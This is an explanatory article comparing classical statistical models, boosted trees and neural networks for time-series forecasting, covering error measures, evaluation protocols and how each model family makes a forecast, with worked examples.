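# Why tree ensembles and classical statistical models often match or beat deep neural forecasters on time-series benchmarks

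## The forecasting task and how forecasts are scored

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values, such as next week's sales of a product or tomorrow's electricity demand. Deep neural networks have dominated image and text processing for years, but they still often lose forecasting competitions and benchmarks to other methods, including boosted decision trees (sums of many small trees of yes-or-no rules) and statistical models that are decades old. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a large network that Google pretrained on other data, with AutoARIMA, a program that picks and fits a small linear model for each series separately. On 1,000 monthly series, TimesFM-3 showed no detectable advantage.

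Neural networks sometimes win. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen forecasters on seven groups of series recorded in 2026, and pretrained networks won on five of the groups. The outcome depends on the series, the information each model receives, and the scoring.

### The task

A time series is a time-ordered sequence of values, usually at equal intervals, written $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The forecast origin is the time of the last known value, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps ahead to forecast. A lag is an earlier value of the series used as an input. For daily sales, lag 7 is the figure for the same weekday last week. Any other input is a covariate. Some covariates, such as public holidays or planned prices, are known in advance. Others, such as measured temperature, are known only up to the forecast origin. Using tomorrow's measured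 temperature as an input is a form of leakage, which is the use of data that would be unavailable at forecast time.

Many series have a trend (a lasting rise or fall in level) or seasonality (a pattern that repeats with a fixed period $m$). For example, $m$ is 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle and 7 for daily data with a weekly cycle. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that neither term has a precise formal definition.

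Two simple forecasts serve as baselines. The naive forecast repeats the last value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value one season earlier. They can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and a model can beat it in a test only by chance. Exchange rates are close to random walks. On 29 daily exchange-rate series, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no clear difference in accuracy between any two of their thirteen methods, which included the seasonal naive forecast.

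### Local models, global models and ensembles

A local model is fitted to a single series, so a retailer with 1,000 products fits 1,000 models. A global model has one set of parameters, estimated from all the series together. It forecasts each product by applying those parameters to that product's own lags.

A global model, trained on many series, has far more training data than a local model, trained on one. Suppose each product has 60 months of history and the model uses 12 lags. One series then yields 48 training examples, each with twelve past values and the value that followed, and a thousand series yield 48,000. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that usually only models with few free parameters can be fitted reliably to a single series, while a global network with millions of parameters can train successfully if there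 are enough related series. They consider local versus global a more useful division than "statistical" versus "machine learning", which they call tribal. Linearity, for instance, doesn't separate the latter two groups, because some exponential smoothing models are nonlinear and some machine-learning models are linear.

An ensemble is the mean or median of forecasts from several models, which can be of any type. In *Foundation or Formula?*, an ensemble of classical models had a lower average error than TimesFM-3 or AutoARIMA, though the gap to TimesFM-3 was too small to count as a real difference. Leaving ensembling out of the classical methods can make a comparison unfair. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) criticizes papers that do this, or tune the classical methods poorly, and then claim that a new network is better.

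### Error measures

Raw errors do not compare across series: a miss of 50 units is trivial for a supermarket's bread and enormous for its saffron. Most tests therefore divide errors by something that reflects the scale of the series. Dividing by the actual value gives a percentage, but the percentage is infinite whenever the actual value is zero, as it often is in daily sales. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid this. In its seasonal form, for one series,

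$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast. The numerator is the average miss over the horizon. The denominator is the average miss that the seasonal naive forecast would have made within the training data. For a non-seasonal series, $m = 1$.

For example, a quarterly series ($m = 4$) might have values 20, 30, 50 and 40 in the first year and 24, 33, 56 and 43 in the second. The year-on-year changes are 4, 3, 6 and 3, and their average, 4, is the denominator of MASE. In the third year the actual values are 27, 38, 60 and 45. A model that forecast 26, 36, 61 and 47 missed by 1, 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the second year and misses by 3, 5, 4 and 2, an average of 3.5, so its MASE is 0.875.

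The seasonal naive forecast did not score exactly 1, because the denominator comes from the training years and the numerator from the test year. A model with a MASE of 0.95 would therefore have been less accurate than the naive forecast here, despite scoring below 1. The naive forecast can also score above 1. In the tests by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, it averaged 0.82 on monthly Wikipedia page views and 2.41 on exchange rates. A MASE means little without a simple forecast's score on the same data for comparison.

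The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, was common in the earlier forecasting competitions:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} \frac{200\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

In the quarterly example, the model scores about 3.8% and the seasonal naive forecast about 9.3%. Despite its name, symmetric MAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 66.7% and a forecast of 150 has an error of only 40%, so a model that tends to forecast too high has an advantage. When the actual value is zero, every forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200%, whether it was 1 or 1,000.

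Both measures score a point forecast, which is a single number for each step. A quantile forecast instead gives a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability $q$. Its score is the quantile loss, $2\max\{q(y-\hat{y}),\,(1-q)(\hat{y}-y)\}$. For a 90% quantile, the loss is nine times as large when the forecast is below the outcome as when it is above the outcome by the same amount.

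### Test periods and rolling origins

Forecasters usually divide a series by date into three parts. They fit the model on the training period, use the validation period to choose its settings, and keep the test period for the final score. A random division, which is normal in other kinds of machine learning, would generally let the model learn from data later than the values it has to predict. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before dividing it also leaks information about the future, though less obviously.

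The quickest test uses one origin and one stretch of future. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in that stretch can make a poor model beat a better one. A test that covers only December is also weak evidence of how well a model forecasts June. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several successive cut-off dates, each time using only the data available by then. The training window can grow as the origin moves or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest values. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) uses the growing window, which suits short series because it keeps the full history.

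*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tests models on 359 days, tunes them on the 180 days before that, and trains them on all earlier data. Every seventh day, each model forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses. With 48 origins, that makes 54,720 forecasts per model. However, all the origins fall on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays.

Testing on one window instead of many can change which model scores best. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) predicted daily particle pollution at one station in Elche, Spain (*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*). On a single split with 2023 as the test year, the boosted-tree program XGBoost had 23 to 30% less error than the naive forecast at every horizon from one to seven days. When they rolled the origin monthly through 2020–2023,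 XGBoost had 19% more error than the naive forecast at one day ahead, and SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, beat XGBoost at all seven horizons.

The result at one station could be due to chance, and the two tests covered different years. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, therefore repeated the comparison with three models at 425 European and 365 American stations. Moving from a single split to a rolling origin changed the best model at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. The difference in test sets did not explain this result. Smaller changes within either design, such as shifting the refitting dates, changed the best model at no more than 4.9% of European stations. When the European comparison included nine models, moving to a rolling origin changed the best model at 60.2% of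 stations. These figures concern one pollutant, but they are a reason to distrust a narrow win on a single test window.

Scoring each series on more windows makes the result more reliable, with diminishing returns. *QuitoBench* (2026) uses between 79 and 1,489 windows per series, depending on the frequency and the horizon, so that no single endpoint decides the result. But neighbouring windows share most of their values, so a thousand of them carry far less information than a thousand separate periods. Benchmarks often use few windows for large collections of series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 windows for the smallest datasets and only one for those with more than 2,000 series. Averaging over many series does make the score steadier, but if they all cover the same calendar weeks, one unusual week affects them all.

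### How the choice of measure changes the winner

The median minimises absolute error and the mean minimises squared error, and on skewed series the two are far apart. For example, if a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four, its median daily sale is 0 and its mean is 2. A constant forecast of 0 has an average absolute error of 2.0, against 2.4 for a constant forecast of 2, so it scores better on absolute error and therefore on MASE. The forecast of 2 scores better on squared error, with an average of 6 against 10. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which every model is scored on absolute error but only the proposed model is trained to minimise it, while the rival models are trained to predict the mean.

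The way errors are weighted across series can also change which model ranks first. Suppose the naive forecast's typical error is 100 units for bread and 2 for saffron. Model A misses by 50 on bread and 1 on saffron; model B misses by 40 and 3. B has the lower total error, 43 against 51, but A has the lower average after each error is divided by the naive one, 0.5 against 0.95. A shop that cares about total volume has reason to prefer B. The M5 retail competition combined the two approaches, scaling the errors of each series and then weighting them by sales value.

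The third choice is between averaging the scores and averaging the ranks, where a model gets rank 1 on each series it forecasts best. Ranks ignore the size of a miss. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, built a case in which averaging ranks selects the wrong model. They drew 100,000 short test sets from a standard normal distribution and compared the 90% quantile of the true distribution with that of a distribution 15% too narrow. With four values per test set, the true model had the better average score (0.35 against 0.36) but the worse average rank (1.59 against 1.41). The too-narrow model forecasts a quantile of 1.09 instead of the correct 1.28. In about 55% of four-value test sets no value exceeds even 1.09, so the lower forecast always scores better. Its large misses are concentrated in the remaining sets,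 but it gets rank 2 whenever it scores worse, however large the difference. With 28 values per set, the true model also had the better average rank, although for the 99% quantile the ranks were still wrong at 28 values and right only at 100.

Corani and colleagues conclude that the average scaled score deserves more trust than the average rank. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi lean towards ranks because one nearly constant series among the 47 in their electricity group made the denominator of MASE almost zero, which pushed the group average of two neural models to around a million. The conclusion from ranks was the same with and without that series. Averaging scaled scores keeps a rare but genuine large miss from being overlooked, while averaging ranks limits the effect of a broken scale factor, so a careful study reports both and investigates any disagreement between them. Corani and colleagues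 found that the criteria converge on the same model when test sets are long.

### Kinds of evidence

Comparisons of trees, classical models and networks come in several kinds, and each can settle only part of the matter.

- Open competitions give many teams the same hidden future to predict, which shows what skilled people achieved with each method but not how much of a win was due to the method and how much to the team.
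- Controlled re-runs put several models through the same series and the same scoring, which isolates the model better, but they cannot rule out that the experimenters tuned one family badly.
- Audits of research benchmarks can reveal that a published win rested on a weak baseline or unsuitable data, without establishing which model is better elsewhere.
- Studies of one field, such as retail, electricity or weather, can test models with the covariates that practitioners have, but their results may not carry over to another field.
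- Simulations let researchers vary one property of a series at a time but cannot show how common that property is; in *Foundation or Formula?*, AutoARIMA had an advantage over TimesFM-3 on one set of simulated series and only tied with it on real ones.
- Tests of pretrained models on public archives cover many fields at once, but they often cannot exclude that a model met the test data in training, and Hyndman adds that a single overall score can hide wide differences between kinds of series.
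- Live tests lock in each forecast before the outcome exists, which rules out training on the answers, but their records are short: Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, report on 32 days of European power-market forecasts.

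## How classical models, boosted trees and neural networks make a forecast

A classical model reduces a series' past to a few running quantities, such as its current level and slope, and extends them into the future. Boosted trees treat forecasting as an ordinary prediction problem on a table, where each row describes one past day. A neural forecaster passes a window of past values through layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable weights.

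### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing dates from the 1950s, and Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, called it still the most popular family of forecasting methods in business and industry. The simplest version keeps one number, the level $\ell_t$, and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t$$

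The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the level is 50, the new value is 60 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the level rises to 53. The level is a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor as the values get older. In this example, the three most recent values have weights of 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147. With $\alpha = 1$ the method becomes the naive forecast. For any $\alpha$, the forecast is the same at every horizon $h$.

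This model has two unknowns, $\alpha$ and the starting level $\ell_0$. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared one-step errors on the training data. The teaching text *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for $\alpha$, but some series need a much higher value so that the forecast adjusts faster. In Hyndman's example of annual oil production, the best value was 0.83.

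Charles Holt added a slope $b_t$ to the method in 1957, and Peter Winters added seasonal offsets $s_t$ in 1960. For a season of $m$ steps, the additive version is

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha\,(y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})\\
b_t &= \beta\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}\\
s_t &= \gamma\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1} - b_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}\\
\hat{y}_{t+h} &= \ell_t + h\,b_t + s_{t+h-m} \quad (h \le m)
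\end{aligned}$$

Each of the first three lines blends the newest evidence with the old estimate. A damped version shrinks the slope at every future step, so the forecast gradually levels off, and a multiplicative version uses seasonal percentages instead of offsets. The whole family is called ETS, short for error, trend and season. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues gave it a statistical framework in which every version has a likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. A program can then fit many versions and keep the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), $2k - 2\log L$, where $L$ is the likelihood and $k$ the number of parameters. Adding a parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises $\log L$ by more than 1.

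Suppose a bakery records two weeks of bread sales. It sells an average of 24 loaves a day in week 1, so the level starts at 24 and each weekday's seasonal offset is that day's sales minus 24. To keep the arithmetic short, this model has no slope, its offsets stay fixed ($\gamma = 0$) and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Day | Week 1 sales | Offset | Week 2 forecast | Week 2 sales | Error | New level | Week 3 forecast |
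|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 20 | −4 | 20 | 24 | +4 | 26 | 25 |
| Tue | 22 | −2 | 24 | 26 | +2 | 27 | 27 |
| Wed | 21 | −3 | 24 | 22 | −2 | 26 | 26 |
| Thu | 23 | −1 | 25 | 27 | +2 | 27 | 28 |
| Fri | 30 | +6 | 33 | 35 | +2 | 28 | 35 |
| Sat | 40 | +16 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 28 | 45 |
| Sun | 12 | −12 | 16 | 18 | +2 | 29 | 17 |

The model makes each week 2 forecast one day ahead. Tuesday's forecast, for instance, is Monday's new level of 26 plus Tuesday's offset of −2, which gives 24. The model makes all the week 3 forecasts on Sunday night, when the level is 29. By then it has reduced fourteen days of sales to eight numbers, the level and the seven offsets, and it forecasts from those alone. It has no input for a price cut or a public holiday.

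### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The "integrated" part means that the model works on differences. If a series drifts up or down, the model replaces it with its changes, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, and adds them back up at the end. It then explains each change by earlier changes and earlier forecast errors:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

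The $\phi$ terms are autoregressive, meaning they use the series' own past values. The $\theta$ terms form the moving-average part, a confusing name for a weighted sum of past errors $\varepsilon$. In ARIMA($p,d,q$), $p$ is the number of autoregressive terms, $d$ is the number of times the model differences the series, and $q$ is the number of past-error terms.

An ARIMA(1,1,1) model with $c = 0$, $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_1 = -0.3$ predicts the next change in a series from the last change and the last forecast error. If the last two values were 100 and 104, and the last forecast was 2 too low, the predicted change is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1.4$ and the forecast is 105.4. For the step after that, the model sets the unknown error to zero, so the predicted change is $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$ and the forecast is 106.1.

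The two classical families, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, overlap. An ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant forecasts $y_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_t$, and if $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$ this is exactly simple exponential smoothing. For seasonal data, ARIMA can also subtract the value one season earlier and add terms at seasonal lags, such as 12 and 24 months. Automatic programs make these choices for each series. Challu, Olivares and colleagues (2022) used one such program as a baseline in *N-HiTS*. It uses statistical tests to choose the differencing, picks the number of terms by AIC and estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

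### Theta

Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos published the Theta method in 2000. It starts from a straight line $a + bt$ through the series and builds "theta lines" by stretching or shrinking the series' departures from it:

$$Z_t(\theta) = \theta\,y_t + (1-\theta)(a + bt)$$

With $\theta = 0$ only the straight line remains. With $\theta = 2$ every departure from that line doubles, which emphasises the short-term behaviour of the series (*Models for optimising the theta method*). The method extends the straight line, forecasts the $\theta = 2$ line with simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. The lecture notes *The Theta Method* (2020) give this equal weighting as the standard choice.

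The Theta method averages a flat forecast from exponential smoothing with a straight line that rises by $b$ per step, so its forecast rises by $b/2$ per step. If a series has grown by 4 units a month, Theta forecasts growth of 2 units a month from a smoothed recent level. Hyndman and Billah (2001) proved in *Unmasking the Theta method* that these forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, a constant added at each step. According to R Documentation's *Theta method*, the R implementation first tests for seasonality, divides out any seasonal pattern, and multiplies it back into the forecasts.

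All these models estimate very few numbers from each series:

| Model | Quantities to estimate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | $\alpha$, $\ell_0$ | 2 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend | $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\ell_0$, $b_0$ | 4 |
| The same with a weekly season in daily data | also $\gamma$ and 6 offsets | 11 |
| The same with a yearly season in monthly data | also $\gamma$ and 11 offsets | 16 |
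| ARIMA(1,1,1) without a constant | $\phi_1$, $\theta_1$ | 2 |
| The same with one seasonal term of each kind | two more coefficients | 4 |
| Theta, no season | $\alpha$, $\ell_0$, $b$ | 3 |

The seasonal offsets sum to zero, so only six of the seven in a weekly season are free. The counts exclude the noise variance, which the models need for prediction intervals.

### Boosted trees on a lag table

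A boosted-tree program such as LightGBM or XGBoost has no built-in way to represent time, so the forecaster has to turn the series into a table. Each row holds one target value and the information known beforehand. The bakery's second week gives seven rows. The first week supplies only inputs, because its days have no value from seven days earlier (lag 7).

| Target day | Lag 1 | Lag 7 | Mean of last 7 days | Weekday | Discount | Target |
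|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 12 | 20 | 24.0 | 1 | no | 24 |
| Tue | 24 | 22 | 24.6 | 2 | no | 26 |
| Wed | 26 | 21 | 25.1 | 3 | no | 22 |
| Thu | 22 | 23 | 25.3 | 4 | no | 27 |
| Fri | 27 | 30 | 25.9 | 5 | yes | 35 |
| Sat | 35 | 40 | 26.6 | 6 | no | 44 |
| Sun | 44 | 12 | 27.1 | 7 | no | 18 |
| Next Mon | 18 | 24 | 28.0 | 1 | no | ? |

The discount column is a covariate, and more covariates can be added as extra columns. The table can also include rows from other products, which makes the model global.

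A regression tree asks yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as "is lag 7 below 26.5?", and each route through the questions ends in a leaf that holds one number. Boosting adds up many such trees. It starts from a constant $F_0$, usually the average target, and at round $k$ fits a small tree $f_k$ to the errors that remain:

$$r_i = y_i - F_{k-1}(x_i), \qquad F_k(x) = F_{k-1}(x) + \eta\, f_k(x)$$

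The learning rate $\eta$ is below 1, so each tree corrects only part of the error. This form applies to squared error; for other losses, the trees fit the loss's gradient.

Boosting on the bakery table, with one question per tree and $\eta = 0.5$, starts from the average target of 28, which leaves errors of −4, −2, −6, −1, +7, +16 and −10. Of all possible questions, "is lag 7 below 26.5?" reduces the squared error most. It separates Friday and Saturday, whose average error is +11.5, from the other five days, whose average is −4.6. Adding half of each average to 28 gives predictions of 33.75 and 25.7. The largest remaining error is Saturday's, +10.25, and the second tree separates Saturday from the other days with the question "is lag 7 above 35?" The other six days have an average error of −1.71, which is again halved. Next Monday has a lag 7 of 24, so its forecast is $28 - 2.3 - 0.85$, or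 about 24.8, compared with 25 from exponential smoothing.

Real models are much larger. By default, LightGBM builds 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each, for a total of up to 3,100 leaf values and 3,000 splits. Nixtla, a company that makes forecasting software, published a tutorial on daily Walmart sales called *Statistical, Machine Learning and Neural Forecasting methods*. Its table has lags 1 to 6, the running average of all earlier values, and six calendar fields. It has no lag 7, so the model has to learn the weekly pattern mainly from the weekday column.

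How the forecaster builds the table matters a great deal. *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues, 2021) describes a naive setup in which XGBoost receives only the covariates for the hour it predicts and no past values. In the paper's own setup, each row holds a whole window of past values followed by the covariates of the window's last time step.

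Trees need little preprocessing of their inputs. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that multiplying a column by a constant leaves the model unchanged, because a split such as "is lag 7 below 26.5?" depends only on the order of the values. LightGBM and XGBoost also accept missing values and categories. The main structural limit is that leaves hold averages of past errors, so the forecasts cannot follow a trend far beyond the training range.

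### Forecasting several steps ahead

The model trained on the bakery's table forecasts one day ahead, but ordering flour may require forecasts for a week. A recursive forecast applies the same one-step model repeatedly, using each forecast as an input to the next. In Tuesday's row, lag 1 is Monday's forecast of 24.8, and the seven-day mean of 28.1 combines six real values with that forecast. Lag 7 is a real value until the eighth day of the forecast. ARIMA forecasts are also recursive, as are those in Nixtla's tutorial, where a single fitted model covers 28 days.

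A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon. The two-day model's table pairs each target with what was known two days earlier, so the table has no lag 1 column and the model never takes a forecast as input. Elsayed and colleagues use one XGBoost regressor per step, or 24 regressors for a 24-hour forecast. They note that the regressors work independently, so the model cannot use relationships between neighbouring hours of the forecast.

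Recursion compounds errors. Suppose the gap between sales and their average shrinks to 0.8 of its size each day, but the fitted model uses 0.9. If sales start 100 units above average, the forecast is off by 10 units after one day (90 against 80) and by 26 after five (59 against 33). A direct five-day model would estimate the five-day factor from pairs of values five days apart. That estimate is usually noisier, but its error isn't compounded from day to day. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, therefore prefer recursion when the horizon is short and the one-step model is very accurate, and direct forecasting when the horizon is long.

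Many neural networks forecast the whole horizon in one pass, which Challu and colleagues call joint forecasting. Like direct forecasting, it avoids feeding forecasts back in as inputs, but it uses one set of weights for all the steps. Zeng and colleagues count it as a kind of direct forecasting.

### DeepAR

DeepAR (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) is a recurrent network designed at Amazon for large collections of related series. A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The state is $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ holds covariates such as price or weekday, whose future values must be known. The network uses the state to compute a probability distribution for $y_t$, such as a normal distribution, or a negative binomial for counts such as units sold. Training adjusts the weights to make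 the actual values as probable as possible. To forecast, the program draws a random value from the distribution for the first step, feeds it back in as the previous value, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. It does this many times and computes quantile forecasts from the resulting range of possible futures. Sales volumes of Amazon's products differ by several orders of magnitude, so DeepAR divides each product's values by one plus their average before they enter the network and scales the output back up. It also picks training examples from high-volume products more often, because these products are rare and the network would otherwise fit them poorly.

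### N-BEATS

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, used neither recurrence nor covariates. Their network takes a window $x$ of past values, between two and seven times as long as the horizon, and passes it through a chain of blocks. Each block begins with four fully connected layers. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

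$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \quad \dots, \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(W_4 h_3 + b_4)$$

Two further matrices turn $h_4$ into two lists of coefficients, $\theta^b$ and $\theta^f$. The block uses them to mix two sets of basic shapes, $v^b$ and $v^f$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i \theta^b_i\, v^b_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i \theta^f_i\, v^f_i$$

The output $\hat{y}$ is the block's partial forecast. The other output, $\hat{x}$, is the backcast, the block's reconstruction of its own input. The next block receives only what the backcast failed to reproduce, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial ones:

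$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$$

For example, with a window of 11, 11, 15, 15 and a horizon of two, a first block that picks up the trend might output the backcast 10, 12, 14, 16 and the partial forecast 18, 20. Subtracting the backcast from the window leaves 1, −1, 1, −1 for the second block. If that block reproduces the zigzag exactly and continues it, it adds 1, −1 to the forecast, which becomes 19, 19, and nothing remains for a third block. Boosted trees also work on leftovers, but theirs are errors in predicting the target, and each tree is final before the next one begins, whereas N-BEATS subtracts from the input window and trains all its blocks together.

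N-BEATS comes in two versions, which differ in the basic shapes they combine to make a forecast. The generic version has 30 blocks with layers 512 units wide, and it learns shapes from the data that may not correspond to anything recognisable. In the interpretable version, the shapes are fixed. Its first three blocks can produce only a smooth curve, $\theta_0 + \theta_1 t + \theta_2 t^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 towards 1 over the horizon. The next three can produce only sums of the waves $\cos(2\pi i t)$ and $\sin(2\pi i t)$, which complete a whole number of cycles within the horizon. The forecast therefore splits into a trend and a seasonal part that a user can plot separately, much as exponential smoothing separates slope and season.

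Oreshkin and colleagues train 180 networks for each horizon and publish the median of their forecasts at each step. They use six window lengths, from $2H$ to $7H$, and for most datasets three training error measures (sMAPE, MASE and the ordinary percentage error). For each of the 18 combinations, they train ten networks from different random starting weights. Two standard ways of restraining a network, randomly switching off units during training and penalising large weights, helped single networks but made the ensemble worse, so they left both out.

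Each generic block has three 512-by-512 matrices with a total of 786,432 weights, so the 30 blocks have more than 23 million. All the series share these weights, whereas classical models estimate separate parameters for each series. Exponential smoothing with trend and season would estimate 16 numbers for each of the 48,000 monthly series in the M4 competition, or 768,000 altogether. One generic network has about 30 times as many.

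### N-HiTS

At long horizons, each N-BEATS block has to produce hundreds of separate values. Challu and colleagues found that large fully connected networks then need a lot of computation and give erratic forecasts. Their model, N-HiTS, keeps the backcasts and the subtraction but makes different blocks work at different time scales by coarsening each block's input and output.

At the input, a pooling layer splits the window into groups of $k$ values and keeps only the largest in each. With $k = 4$, the values 3, 8, 5 and 2 become 8. A block with a large $k$ therefore receives little fine detail, but it needs fewer weights and still covers the whole window.

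On the output side, a block produces only $\lceil rH \rceil$ coefficients for a horizon of $H$ steps, where the "expressiveness ratio" $r$ is at most 1. The coefficients are forecasts at widely spaced times, and straight lines fill the gaps. Between neighbouring points $t_1$ and $t_2$ the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_\tau = \theta_{t_1} + \frac{\theta_{t_2} - \theta_{t_1}}{t_2 - t_1}\,(\tau - t_1)$$

If a block gives 10 and 22 for two times four hours apart, the hours between get 13, 16 and 19.

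A 30-day forecast of hourly data has a horizon of 720. Challu and colleagues use an input window five times as long, 3,600 hours, and three blocks. One of the configurations they consider works out as follows:

| Block | Pooling size | Values entering | Spacing of coefficients | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 225 | 168 hours (a week) | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 450 | 24 hours (a day) | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,600 | 1 hour | 720 |

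The first block can produce only a slow curve, with about one point a week. After the subtraction, the second block adds changes from day to day, and the third adds the hourly pattern. The forecast is the sum of all three. Producing fewer points also reduces the number of weights, since a layer of 512 units needs 368,640 weights to produce 720 values but only 2,560 to produce five. Challu and colleagues tried other orders and found that the coarse block should come first. They chose the pooling sizes and spacings on validation data, from five options for each, and some of the spacings match known cycles such as the day and the week.

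### Transformers and DLinear

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, work on a list of items called tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one; in a forecasting transformer it is a single time step or a patch, a short run of consecutive values. The network turns each token into a vector and computes three further vectors from it: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the attention step, each token's new vector is a weighted average of all the values:

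$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If training has made the keys of earlier Saturdays match the query of this Saturday's token, that token could give them most of its weight. The formula has no term for order, so shuffling the past leaves each average the same. The network therefore has to add a code for position to every token. Zeng and colleagues argue that this code only partly preserves the order, which matters more in a series of numbers than in a sentence.

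*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, a transformer that groups neighbouring values into patches and treats each patch as one token. It cuts a window of 336 values into overlapping patches of 16 that start 8 steps apart, which gives 42 tokens instead of 336. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons falls from 112,896 to 1,764. A patch can also contain a rise or a dip, which a single hour's value can't show. PatchTST first subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and reverses this at the end. It forecasts each series only from that series' own past, using the same weights for all series, and a final linear layer turns the processed patches into the whole horizon at once. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), patching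 has since become widespread in forecasting transformers.

Zeng and colleagues built DLinear as a simple baseline to test whether such machinery is necessary. It takes a moving average of the input window to get a trend $X_t$, and the remainder is $X_s = X - X_t$. As *EMForecaster* (2025) describes, the method first extends the window at both ends by repeating its first and last values, so that the average covers every time step. DLinear then multiplies each part by its own matrix and adds the results:

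$$\hat{X} = W_t X_t + W_s X_s$$

With 336 past values and a horizon of 96, the two matrices contain 64,512 weights, which all the series in the dataset use. There are no hidden layers and no ReLU. Because a moving average is itself a weighted sum, $X_t = AX$ for some fixed matrix $A$, and the whole model reduces to

$$\hat{X} = \big(W_t A + W_s (I - A)\big) X$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A single matrix could therefore represent every forecast that DLinear can make, and splitting off the trend only changes how training arrives at the weights. Each future value is a fixed weighted sum of past values, as in an autoregression with 336 lags and a separate equation for each step ahead. In a transformer the attention weights $a_{ij}$ change with every new window, whereas DLinear applies the same weights to a quiet week and to a week with a heatwave.

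## The M3 and M4 competitions

In an open forecasting competition, the organisers publish the early part of each series and keep the end hidden. Entrants forecast the hidden part, and the organisers score all the forecasts with a measure announced in advance. Entrants choose their own methods, so each method is used by someone who knows it well, whereas a researcher who runs ten methods for one paper is rarely expert in all ten. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, consider competitions a fairer way to compare methods for that reason.

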